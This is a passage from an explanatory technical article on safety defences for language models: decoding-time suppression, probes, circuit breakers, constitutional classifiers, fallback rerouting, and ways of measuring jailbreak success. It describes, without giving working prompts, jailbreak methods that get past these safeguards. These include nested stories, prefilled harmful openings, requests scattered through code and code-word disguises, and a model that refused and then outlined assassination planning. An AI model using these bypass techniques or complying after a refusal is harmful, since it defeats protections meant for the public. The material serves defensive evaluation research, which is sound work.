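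That search can miss a great deal. In one attack, the user asks for a story in which characters write further stories, with the harmful request buried inside. With SafeDecoding on the open model Guanaco, the attack's measured success fell from 100% to 2%, but GPT-4 gave the replies an average harm score of 2.54, on a scale where 1 means harmless and 5 means extremely harmful. In one reply, the model apologized that it could not write the story, then offered an overview of how the characters might plan a weapon for an assassination. Xu and colleagues counted 31 replies out of 250 in which the model refused and then went along with the request. SafeDecoding had steered only the first two tokens, so the model could abandon its refusal after that.

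Because the method works by making refusals more likely, it also depends on the model having learned to refuse. On Dolphin, a model whose developer had removed its safety training, the method reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests only from 90% to 66%, and the nested-story attack still succeeded every time.

### Control beyond the opening

An attacker who supplies the start of the answer can bypass SafeDecoding almost completely. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) gave Llama-2-7B the first 20 tokens of harmful answers. The attack succeeded 34% of the time without a defence, 35% with SafeDecoding and 6% with their own method.

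The expert is TinyLlama, a much smaller model trained with Qi and colleagues' method to refuse even after a response has begun harmfully. It also speeds up the large model by drafting several tokens, which the large model checks all at once. This takes less time than writing them one by one, and it cut the time per token by 29% on Llama-2-13B.

The same drafts provide the trigger. Over each short stretch of text, the software calculates

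match ratio = drafted tokens accepted / tokens in the stretch

If the software accepts six of seven drafted tokens, the ratio is 0.86, which suggests an ordinary request. If it accepts only two, the ratio is 0.29, which suggests that the large model is complying where the small one would refuse.

When the ratio is high, the software mostly chooses among tokens that both models rank highly, and the small model supplies 30% of the combined probability. When the ratio is low, it accepts candidates from either model's list, and the small model supplies 80%. The wider list matters because "Sorry" is an unlikely word in the middle of a harmful answer, so a list of shared tokens would probably leave it out, however cautious the small model was.

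Because the software needs some text before it can calculate a ratio, the model may write a few words of the harmful answer before the stronger setting takes over. Like steering, the small model also silently degrades harmless answers. On Llama-2-13B, the score on grade-school math fell from 32.3% to 26.5%.

The new method was less prone to wrongful refusals than SafeDecoding. Wang and colleagues tested both on harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects:

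| Llama-2-7B | Refusals according to a model judge | Replies containing refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| SafeDecoding | 28.4% | 65.6% |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | 20.8% | 30.4% |

The large gap between the two columns for SafeDecoding suggests that many replies began like refusals and then answered anyway. For a harmless request, such a reply is awkward but still useful.

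Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Root Defence Strategies*, check every token without a second language model. They trained a small classifier on the model's representations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. At each step, their program takes the most likely next tokens, predicts the representation that would follow each one, and scores it:

score = w · Vᵀ(h − u) + b

Here h is the predicted representation, u is the average over the training requests, V keeps only the main directions of variation, and w and b are the parameters the classifier learned.

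When the request was harmful, the classifier unexpectedly rated words from refusals as more "harmful" than words from compliant answers. Zeng and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank the candidates, and the program picks the highest-ranked one.

Logit suppression can change an answer from compliance to refusal mid-sentence. When asked how best to steal a car, the model wrote "The best way of stealing a car is not advisable" and warned about the law. The sentence is clumsy, but most readers would recognize it as a refusal. The reply then recommended other ways to get a car "without permission", such as renting one, so choosing each word for safety didn't guarantee that the whole reply made sense.

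On Vicuna-7B, this method reduced compliance on the hardest set of harmful requests from 89% to 16%, while SafeDecoding reduced it to 21%. It refused none of the harmless but sensitive requests, while SafeDecoding refused 64%. But this method can only reorder the candidates the model already ranks highly. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that if none of those candidates leads to a refusal, the model may be unable to refuse. If they all do, it will refuse even a harmless request.

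### Perplexity as a measure of fluency

Researchers often check for broken text with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a passage:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

where n is the number of tokens. This equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. If a scoring model gives the words "Fold the sheet" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4. If the text is "Fold }} ner" and the last two tokens each get a probability of 0.001, it rises to 126.

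Perplexity depends on the scoring model and the kind of text, so it is mainly useful for comparing methods within one study. Low perplexity also doesn't mean an answer is good. A fluent false statement can have low perplexity, and so can a long run of "ner ner ner", because the repetition soon becomes predictable.

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) uses perplexity to compare ways of making text less toxic. Its tests on GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, include several methods that adjust token probabilities. One, RAD, uses a learned reward model to favor less toxic continuations, and an operator can set how strongly.

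| GPT-2 Large | Average of the highest toxicity scores | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.59 | 4.1 |
| RAD, strength 50 | 0.21 | 5.5 |
| RAD, strength 75 | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| RAD, strength 100 | 0.13 | 7.2 |

Increasing the strength from no control to 50 brought most of the benefit. Going from 50 to 100 reduced toxicity by another 0.08 but added more perplexity than the first increase. GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives and was not trained to refuse, so successful suppression produces a milder continuation with no notice that anything has changed.

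Another method, SASA, barely reduced toxicity, which stayed at about 0.58 at every strength. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to the low temperature they used, 0.1. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax, so a low temperature widens the gaps between them. A penalty subtracted after this division can therefore work well at one temperature and have almost no effect at another. At 0.1, logits of 4 and 3 become 40 and 30, which makes the first token about 22,000 times as likely as the second. Subtracting 2 from the 40 still leaves the first token almost 3,000 times as likely.

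### When control breaks the text

Much larger increases in perplexity appear in a comparison by Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*. They studied text diffusion models, which fill in many positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD) adapts suppression to these models by comparing their predictions with a collection of unsafe texts:

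p_new = p + w(p − p_unsafe)

The formula resembles SafeDecoding's, but it steers the model away from unsafe text without steering it toward a refusal. Yusuf and colleagues' method, SADDER, makes the same change only at positions where the model's representation looks harmful.

The table shows results for Dream-7B-Base on 600 prompts likely to draw out toxic text, except in the last column, which uses a separate set of harmless prompts.

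| Dream-7B-Base | Unsafe replies | Perplexity, toxic prompts | Perplexity, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 46.8% | 18 | 15 |
| SAD | 33.4% | 26 | 23 |
| SADDER | 35.9% | 29 | 18 |
| CSD | 32.9% | 1,183 | 3,397 |
| Best of eight attempts | 24.6% | 17 | 17 |

The extreme values come from CSD, which is not a form of logit suppression. It steers the model's representations away from a harmful direction, then erases and rewrites tokens that still look harmful. The two methods that adjust probabilities made the text somewhat less fluent, but did far less damage than CSD. CSD reduced unsafe replies by only half a percentage point more than SAD did.

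CSD does not always damage text this badly. On the same model, with prompts from another dataset and steering at a different layer, perplexity rose only from 13 to 18, but the unsafe rate also barely changed, at 38.6% compared with 38.7%. Yusuf and colleagues chose each method's settings by how far they lowered the unsafe rate and measured quality on harmless prompts afterward, so the selection did not penalize settings that ruined the text. Generating eight replies and keeping the one a scoring model rated highest was safer and more fluent, but took eight times as much computation.

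Broken text also makes safety harder to measure, because a defence's apparent success can depend on which model judges the replies. Yusuf and colleagues tested DiffuGuard, a defence that rewrites suspicious passages, on a version of Dream trained to follow instructions. Under one jailbreak, the defence raised the perplexity of the replies from 11 to 537. Two judge models then rated the complete replies. By one model's ratings, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 33%, but the other rated 84% of the replies unsafe, slightly more than without the defence.

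Suppressing harmful text can make refusals less common. One version of SADDER applied SAD everywhere for the first few rounds, then selectively. On the instruction-following Dream model, it cut refusals of harmless requests from 55.5% to 17.9%. But on requests that the model should decline, refusals fell from 99.5% to 91.5%, and harmful replies rose from zero to 6.9%.

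## Detectors that halt the answer and issue a notice

A detector can block a harmful answer without garbling the output because it doesn't change the model's weights, representations or token scores. It monitors the representations or the text as the model writes. When the detector's score passes a threshold, the surrounding software stops generation and issues its own message.

### A probe in place of a circuit breaker

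To build the probes mentioned earlier, Zou and colleagues ran the circuit breakers' harmful and harmless training examples through the original models. They recorded the representation at every token of each reply, at layer 16 in Mistral and at the last layer in Llama-3, and trained the probes to tell the two sets apart. A linear probe typically calculates

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

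where h is the representation, and w and b are learned. If w were (1, −0.5) and b were −2, a representation of (3, 4) would score −1 before the conversion, which gives a probability of 27%. A representation of (5, 2) would score 2, which gives 88%. Zou and colleagues also trained a small neural network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, which can recognize patterns that a weighted sum misses.

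During testing, the software checked every token the model generated and replaced the answer with the refusal message if the probe flagged even one. A false alarm is therefore more likely in a longer answer. If each harmless token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off the probe, independently of the others, the software would halt about 5% of harmless 500-token answers.

To compare the probes fairly with circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues set the thresholds so that the probes blocked 3.6% of harmless WildChat requests on Mistral and 6.2% on Llama-3, almost the same shares as with circuit breakers. The table shows attack success rates for the neural-network probe.

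| Attack | Mistral, refusal training only | Mistral, probe | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama-3, refusal training only | Llama-3, probe | Llama-3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 57.8% | 12.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks written by a model | 85.8% | 26.2% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
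| Optimized suffix | 88.7% | 14.6% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| Optimized input vectors | 92.1% | 13.0% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 32.6% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

The probe achieved about 96% of the circuit breakers' reduction in attack success on Mistral and 87% on Llama-3. The linear probe did a little worse, with average attack success rates of 19.0% and 9.0%. Much of the protection therefore doesn't depend on garbling the text, and a developer can get it while showing a message that people understand. But on Llama-3, more than twice as many attacks got past the probe as got past the circuit breakers.

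The attackers didn't know about the probe and didn't optimize against it. This matters most for the suffixes and input vectors, which a program tunes against the model's computation. Circuit breakers are part of that computation, so an attack tuned on the protected model is also tuned against its safeguard. The probe sits outside the computation, so the same attack isn't tuned against it. An attacker who could read the probe's score might do considerably better, and Zou and colleagues warn that adversarial attacks can generally defeat probes easily. They attribute the probe's good results here to checking the whole answer as the model writes it.

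A probe that reads only the prompt can act before any text appears. Yunis and colleagues tested one in a study of keeping models on topic. It averaged the model's representations across the prompt at each layer, joined the averages and passed them to a small network that accepted or rejected the request. It rejected off-topic requests well whether or not the training examples were varied, but it sometimes rejected permitted ones too.

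### Replacing garble with a notice

A developer can also combine the two methods. Zou and colleagues proposed a way to do this but didn't build it. When a circuit breaker activates, it leaves signs in the model's representations that a probe could be trained to recognize. The software could then stop generation and tell the user that the model won't continue because the request seems harmful.

One sign is the angle between the protected model's representation and the original's, but measuring it requires running both models. The representation's length is easier to check because that requires running only the protected model. In the earlier two-number example, a representation of (3, 4) has length 5. If the circuit breaker moves it to (40, −30), its length becomes 50, which a simple threshold would detect. If it moves to (4, −3), its length stays at 5, so the threshold would not detect the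 change.

The measurements by Zou and colleagues suggest that a detector based on length would often work if applied at the right layer. When they gave the models the opening of an answer about making a bomb, the lengths rose clearly at layer 20 but not much at layer 10. In the Mistral test that disguised a drug's name with hyphens, the angle changed only slightly, but the lengths in later layers rose sharply once the model began to write.

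This combination is safer than a harmfulness probe alone when detection fails. A probe that misses an attack may let the harmful answer through, whereas if the detector for a tripped circuit breaker fails, the user gets garbled text because the circuit breaker has still disrupted the answer. People whose harmless requests trip the circuit breaker would also usually see a notice instead of garbled text.

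### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses halting detectors in its commercial models. It writes a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. It then generates artificial examples from those rules and trains classifiers on them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but blocked too many harmless requests. A revised version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents the system's successor, reports that the revised version also required 23% more computation.

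The 2025 design used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers hid forbidden requests by scattering the pieces through a harmless-looking program and having the model reassemble them. They also disguised the answers by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt.

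Running a large exchange classifier on everything takes a lot of computation, so the final system begins with a linear probe on the model's own representations. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds very little work. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token.

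When the probe's score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the probe gives 2, the classifier gives −4, and the system halts answers that score above zero. The weighted sum is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the answer continues and the user never learns of the check. The probe can therefore be quite sensitive without causing many false alarms.

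Cunningham and colleagues also averaged the probe's logits over 16 tokens at a time during training. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 20, the average is −2.5, and the text still counts as harmless. Under the rule in Zou and colleagues' experiment, that one token would probably have ended the answer. In use, the software keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens.

A further difficulty is that each training label covers a whole exchange, although a harmful answer may begin innocently. Cunningham and colleagues weighted the loss at each position t by

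weight(t) = e^(z(t)/τ) / Σ e^(z(s)/τ)

where z is the averaged logit, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ, set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. If three positions have averaged logits of −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. The probe can then rate a harmless opening as harmless, even when the answer later turns harmful, at almost no cost. A confident false alarm on a harmless exchange gets a heavy weight, which suits a system in which one alarm ends the answer.

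Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by paying people to look for jailbreaks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They called a jailbreak high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute for safeguards, relative to the older design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
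|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate of successful attacks, but the differences among the three newer designs are uncertain because attacks on them succeeded only one, two and five times. The saving in computation is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

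These tests partly address the caveat about the earlier probe experiment, because people spent over 1,700 hours attacking the complete system and could change their approach when an attempt failed. The tests don't cover an attacker who can compute exactly how each change to the prompt affects the probe's score.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the probe escalated about 5.5% of requests. The rate includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so false alarms can't have exceeded 0.05% of requests, but they could still have made up most of the refusals. A 0.05% rate is five refusals per 10,000 requests. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, the other four refusals would be false alarms.

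### What a program receives after a halt

In 2025, when one of Anthropic's classifiers halted a response, the calling program received little more than the stop reason "refusal" and whatever text the model had already produced. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* told developers to supply their own message for users. The current programming interface (API) also returns a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a one-sentence explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to display the explanation but not to write programs that depend on its wording, which can change.

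A program calling the model can tell a classifier halt from other blocks by its stop reason. A request that fails the API's input checks returns an error code instead, and a refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text. Because a classifier halt returns HTTP 200, the standard success code, operators who monitor only error codes will miss it.

Developers can have another model answer a request that a classifier has blocked, which Anthropic calls fallback. On the API, developers have to switch it on, and can then accept Anthropic's choice of model or name up to three of their own. The response identifies the model that answered. It also includes a marker that shows where the output switches from one model to the other and gives the block's category, if it has one.

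For about an hour after a fallback, the API may send further requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute model. Those responses still name the model that answered, but they don't contain the marker, because no classifier blocked those turns. A program that checks only for the marker would misidentify them as coming from the original model.

In Anthropic's own apps, fallback is on by default for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the answer. The conversation then stays with the substitute model until the user switches back. For users who turn fallback off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

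A fallback gives the user a useful next step, but it doesn't always perform as well as the model it replaces. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on Agents' Last Exam, a test of agents' work. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the change of model may not explain the whole gap. Researchers could also mistake a substitute's results for Fable 5's, so Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, records classifier halts and their categories when no substitute answers.

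Fallback also replaced Anthropic's hidden limits on frontier AI research. The system card passage that Willison (2026) quotes lists the methods Anthropic had planned to use to make answers less effective, including changes to the prompt, steering vectors and small adjustments to the weights. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports Anthropic's later announcement that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The API now has a refusal category for these requests. Anthropic had hidden the limits because attackers can probe visible safeguards, which therefore take longer to make robust enough to release.

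### OpenAI's filters, errors and rerouting

OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe its first stage as a fast classifier that checks whether content concerns a sensitive topic, such as biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempted jailbreaks instead of topics.

According to its developer documentation, OpenAI may also temporarily withdraw an organization's access to certain models if suspicious cybersecurity activity in the organization's traffic passes a threshold. Requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". A program can easily recognize this code, but the request that receives it may be harmless, because earlier traffic caused the block.

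OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send flagged requests to a different model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) advises users who suspect a mistake to run a short test command and check the model name in the response. Users can detect the rerouting this way, but a model name in a data field is much easier to overlook than a notice in the conversation. People who do legitimate security work can verify their identity to apply for broader access, under a program OpenAI announced in February 2026.

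### Text that appears before the halt

When an app streams its answers, the paper-boat user might see "Fold the sheet in half, then bring the corners" followed by a notice. Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output after a halt. An app can remove the text from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it.

If a detector halts a streamed answer partway through and fallback is enabled, a substitute model continues from the text already on the screen, and a marker shows where it took over. If the developer requested the complete answer at once, the API leaves out the blocked model's partial text and the substitute starts from the beginning.

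Late halts also make attack success rates harder to measure. When Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on stored jailbreaks, they counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, which they acknowledge may underestimate attack success. A halt at the last sentence of a harmful answer would count the same as a halt at the first, even though the user might have read nearly all of the answer.

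The obvious remedy is to hold the text back. In *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model starts writing while a separate system examines the prompt. The software stores the answer and releases it only if the prompt passes. Otherwise, it sends a refusal instead. Because both processes run at the same time, the delay depends mainly on the slower one.

Their detector rewrites the prompt as a structured summary, reconstructs the request from that summary and checks whether important information was lost. It also checks the original prompt for harmful intent. On Qwen2.5-72B, the detector reduced the success rate of attacks disguised as code from 15.2% to 0.1%, and of a broader set of jailbreaks from 29.3% to 10.0%. It wrongly blocked 2.2% of ordinary requests and 1.6% of harmless requests that sound alarming.

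This design prevents a blocked prompt from leaking part of an answer, but it can't catch harmful content that becomes apparent only as the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues found that requests split into scattered pieces often became detectable only after the model had begun to reassemble them. Checking the whole answer before releasing any of it would close this gap but delay the answer. At 50 tokens a second, a user would wait ten seconds for a 500-token answer. The delay matters less when the recipient is a program that needs the complete answer anyway.

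### Notices without a useful reason

A notice shows that something stopped the answer, but the reason may be vague or missing. On Anthropic's API, the category and explanation fields are empty when a refusal doesn't fit a named category. Even a named category may not show the user what to change. Anthropic's sample explanation for a cybersecurity block says only that the request "could enable cyber harm".

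Content outside the user's message may also trigger a notice. In Anthropic's apps, the classifiers check everything Fable 5 reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Someone who asks for a summary of a document might see a security notice because of a passage they haven't read.

If the material that triggered the classifier stays in the conversation, later requests may trigger it again. Anthropic therefore tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the block, or clear the history. Users can do this too, but only if they can work out which part was responsible.

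### False alarms and missed attacks

Most users of Fable 5 probably see few notices, but people in certain fields can see many. At the model's launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many requests and the newer classifiers have a much broader scope. Anthropic had blocked most requests about biology and chemistry so that it could release the model sooner.

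Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers with a "safety margin". They block some requests that Anthropic expects to be harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. After researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

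Better training can reduce false alarms without simply raising the threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Questions about symptoms and lab results now get through much more often, but the classifier still blocks professional work in areas such as virology and drug development.

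False alarms can also cost customers money. To discourage large-scale attempts to get around its classifiers, Anthropic charges for some requests that they block before the model writes anything. It limits these charges to categories where it finds few false alarms, including biology but not cybersecurity. If a classifier halts an answer partway through, the customer pays for the prompt and the text already sent, whatever the category.

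Attackers can still get past these systems. Paid testers found no jailbreak that fully defeated the version with two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts found one with automated tools and considerable effort. The disguises that fool a classifier can also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the detector this way sees no notice and may get a wrong answer.

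## Telling a deliberate stop from a malfunction

When a halting detector stops an answer, it can leave a machine-readable code. The other methods usually leave only the reply, so researchers calculating attack success rates and operators reading their logs have to infer from the text whether a safety intervention acted.

### Two success rates from the same replies

Suppose researchers attack the paper-boat model with 100 forbidden requests now that it has a circuit breaker. The model gives folding instructions 5 times, refuses 60 times and writes garbled text 35 times. The researchers score the replies in two ways. A harm judge looks for forbidden content, while a keyword rule searches for phrases such as "I can't" and counts any reply without one as a successful attack.

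| Replies | Harm judge | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 sets of instructions | Success | Success |
| 60 refusals | Failure | Failure |
| 35 garbled replies | Failure | Success |
| Attack success rate | 5% | 40% |

The harm judge gives the better estimate of danger, since nobody can fold a boat from garbled text, but it doesn't show whether users saw a refusal or garbled text. The keyword rate would fall to 5% if all 35 garbled replies became refusals and rise to 100% if all 60 refusals became garbled. The harm judge's rate would stay at 5% in both cases.

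Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, found a gap like this in models that accept both images and text. They trained the models to stop giving harmful answers, using only examples that contained images, and then tested them on 72 text-only requests. They scored the responses with a keyword rule based on 28 refusal phrases and used Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, as the harm judge.

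| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attack success by keyword rule | Attack success by harm judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.6% | 36.1% |
| Standard training | 40.3% | 13.9% |
| Balaji and colleagues' method | 43.1% | 1.4% |

The paper's own method looks slightly worse than standard training on one measure and almost perfect on the other. The difference comes largely from replies that loop. When a user asked which household chemicals could make a poison, the model repeated the question seven times. In reply to another request, it wrote "I'm not sure I understand the question" twelve times. The keyword rule counted both replies as successful attacks.

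Three people also labelled 175 replies from these experiments, counting both refusals and nonsense as safe. They judged 69% of the keyword rule's "successes" to be unsafe, and 90% of the replies that the harm judge had flagged. The keyword rule missed 28% of all the unsafe replies. Its list included words such as "illegal" and "dangerous", so a harmful answer with a warning would count as a refusal. The harm judge missed 49% of all the unsafe replies. It missed 74% of those the models wrote after training, when they often gave away only part of the harmful content, so the drop to 1.4% is less certain than it looks.

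### Empty jailbreaks

Many early jailbreak studies measured little more than whether the model had refused. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that this could be badly misleading. An earlier study had reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4, and had printed the start of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full replies, they found mostly empty or incoherent text with nothing usable about explosives.

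Their alternative, StrongREJECT, uses a judge model to rate how specific and how convincing each reply is. It rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply that scores 0.75 for being specific and 0.25 for being convincing gets 0.5. A refusal gets 0 because of the first factor, and an incoherent reply gets 0 because of the second.

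Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies from four models, covering 17 kinds of jailbreak, and compared the ratings with scores from automated evaluators.

| Evaluator | Average score above the human rating (0–1 scale) | Agreement with people on how the jailbreaks rank |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | −0.394 |
| Judge asked whether the model refused | 0.354 | −0.291 |
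| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.012 | 0.846 |

The last column is a correlation, where 1 means the same ranking and −1 means the reverse. The phrase search therefore tended to rank less useful jailbreaks near the top. A likely reason is that the jailbreaks that best prevent refusals also damage the answers most. Souly and colleagues tested this separately and found that rewriting prompts as jailbreaks made models considerably less able to respond to them.

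Zou and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier when they tested attacks on circuit breakers, so garbled replies shouldn't have inflated the measured attack success rates. But a jailbreak can itself cause a garbled reply, so the circuit breaker may not be responsible. To find out, researchers would need to run the same attack on the original model, without the circuit breaker, and compare how often each version produces garbled replies.

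The choice of evaluator still matters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluators on the same judge model and found substantial differences in how well they matched human labels. StrongREJECT did well on both sets of test replies, while evaluators that relied on a single overall verdict did worse. Scores dropped on a set that left out refusals and kept only ambiguous cases.

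### Garbled replies to harmless requests

A keyword rule counts a garbled reply as an answer because the reply contains no refusal phrase. This error would make a circuit breaker look better than it is when a test uses harmless requests to measure over-refusal, and worse than it is when the test uses attacks.

This is why Zou and colleagues added a perplexity score when they counted blocked WildChat requests. But perplexity can be low for repetitive text, which broken models often write. Yunis and colleagues searched for repetition directly, and also for nine refusal phrases. They looked for the phrases only in the first 30 characters of a response because words like "cannot" often appear later in ordinary answers.

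They adjusted the repetition rule on 90 replies until its only mistake was missing a string of punctuation marks that never repeated. It raised no false alarms, but they tested it on the same replies they had used to adjust it, which may overstate its accuracy. Even if a fresh sample of 90 harmless replies produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be up to about 3.3% (3 divided by 90, a standard approximation for 95% confidence). At that rate, a service with a million harmless replies a day would get about 33,000 false alarms a day. Song choruses and tables full of zeros could trigger the rule because they also repeat.

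Yunis and colleagues found that these simple rules worked much better than a judge model they could run on their own machines. By contrast, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of more than 7 million replies, treats rules as insufficient for soft refusals, partial help and answers that begin with a safety warning. The findings probably differ because the models did. Yunis and colleagues had told theirs to refuse with one fixed sentence, and their circuit breakers tended to fail by repeating words, whereas general-purpose models decline in many more ways.

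### Giving each reply more than one score

A judge can avoid some of this confusion by answering two questions about each reply. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), the judge decides whether the model declined or deflected the request, and separately whether it provided useful harmful content. The answers sort replies into four groups:

| | Useful harmful content | No useful harmful content |
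|---|---|---|
| **Model declines or deflects** | Refusal followed by an answer | Explicit refusal or dodge |
| **Model doesn't decline** | Harmful compliance | Garbled output, decoy or very weak answer |

On the question about harmful content, the judge agreed closely with a person who labelled 185 of the replies, with a kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The invented results from the paper-boat model would now show 60 replies at the top right and 35 at the bottom right, so the garbled replies would no longer be hidden in one of two totals. They would still be grouped with decoys, which look nothing like them.

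A fluency score would separate a deliberate stop from a malfunction. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to forget facts about invented people, then had a judge score each reply separately for appropriate refusal, avoiding leaks of the forbidden answer, and naturalness. A version of their method without the part that teaches the model to refuse scored 4.88 out of 5 for avoiding leaks, compared with 4.90 for the full method. For appropriate refusal it scored only 1.09, which on their scale means that it mostly guessed, while the full method scored 4.42. An evaluation that checked only for leaks would have rated the two versions about the same.

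Sun and colleagues make the same criticism of standard tests of whether knowledge has been removed from a model. These tests measure how far a reply differs from the right answer, so a made-up birthplace can score as well as an honest "I don't know".

Chen and colleagues published the scores for refusal and leaks, and kept naturalness as an extra check. For a circuit breaker, naturalness would be the most informative of the three, since garbled text should score well on leaks and badly on naturalness. The judge in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) rates fluency from 0 to 10, with the lowest scores for incomprehensible text. It scores refusal and made-up information separately.

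More detailed scoring is harder to do consistently. The two judge models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* sorted replies into three categories, but the main analysis uses only "safe" and "unsafe" because the judges agreed much more often about borderline replies with just those two labels. A researcher could report the simple harm rate as the main result, with the share of garbled replies beside it, to show how a defence failed without relying on every fine distinction.

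### What an operator can learn from a refusal

Unlike researchers running a test, an operator doesn't know which requests are attacks and has to decide which of many ordinary-looking conversations to examine. The usual argument for refusals is that they make this easier, because software can count them, they come with a reason, and they show which conversations deserve attention.

Counting refusals is the simplest of these benefits, but the total is hard to interpret. Refusals might rise because of more attacks, a more cautious model or new customers who work with sensitive material. They might fall because a jailbreak has started to work. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four models on Chinese safety questions, and the share of unsafe replies ranged from 11.1% for Qwen3.5-397B to 28.4% for Kimi-K2.5. The models' refusal rates didn't explain their order. To judge how safe a model is,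 an operator therefore also has to sample the replies that aren't refusals.

The reason a model gives for refusing is useful if it is true, but it can be misleading. Chen and colleagues steered Qwen3-VL-8B toward "I don't know" without changing its weights. On 120 multiple-choice questions, the steered model wrote exactly that 92.5% of the time and never gave the right answer. When it had to reply with a letter from A to D, it chose correctly 45.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 64.2% for the unsteered model.

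These scores include lucky guesses. If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, then

score = k + (1 − k)/4

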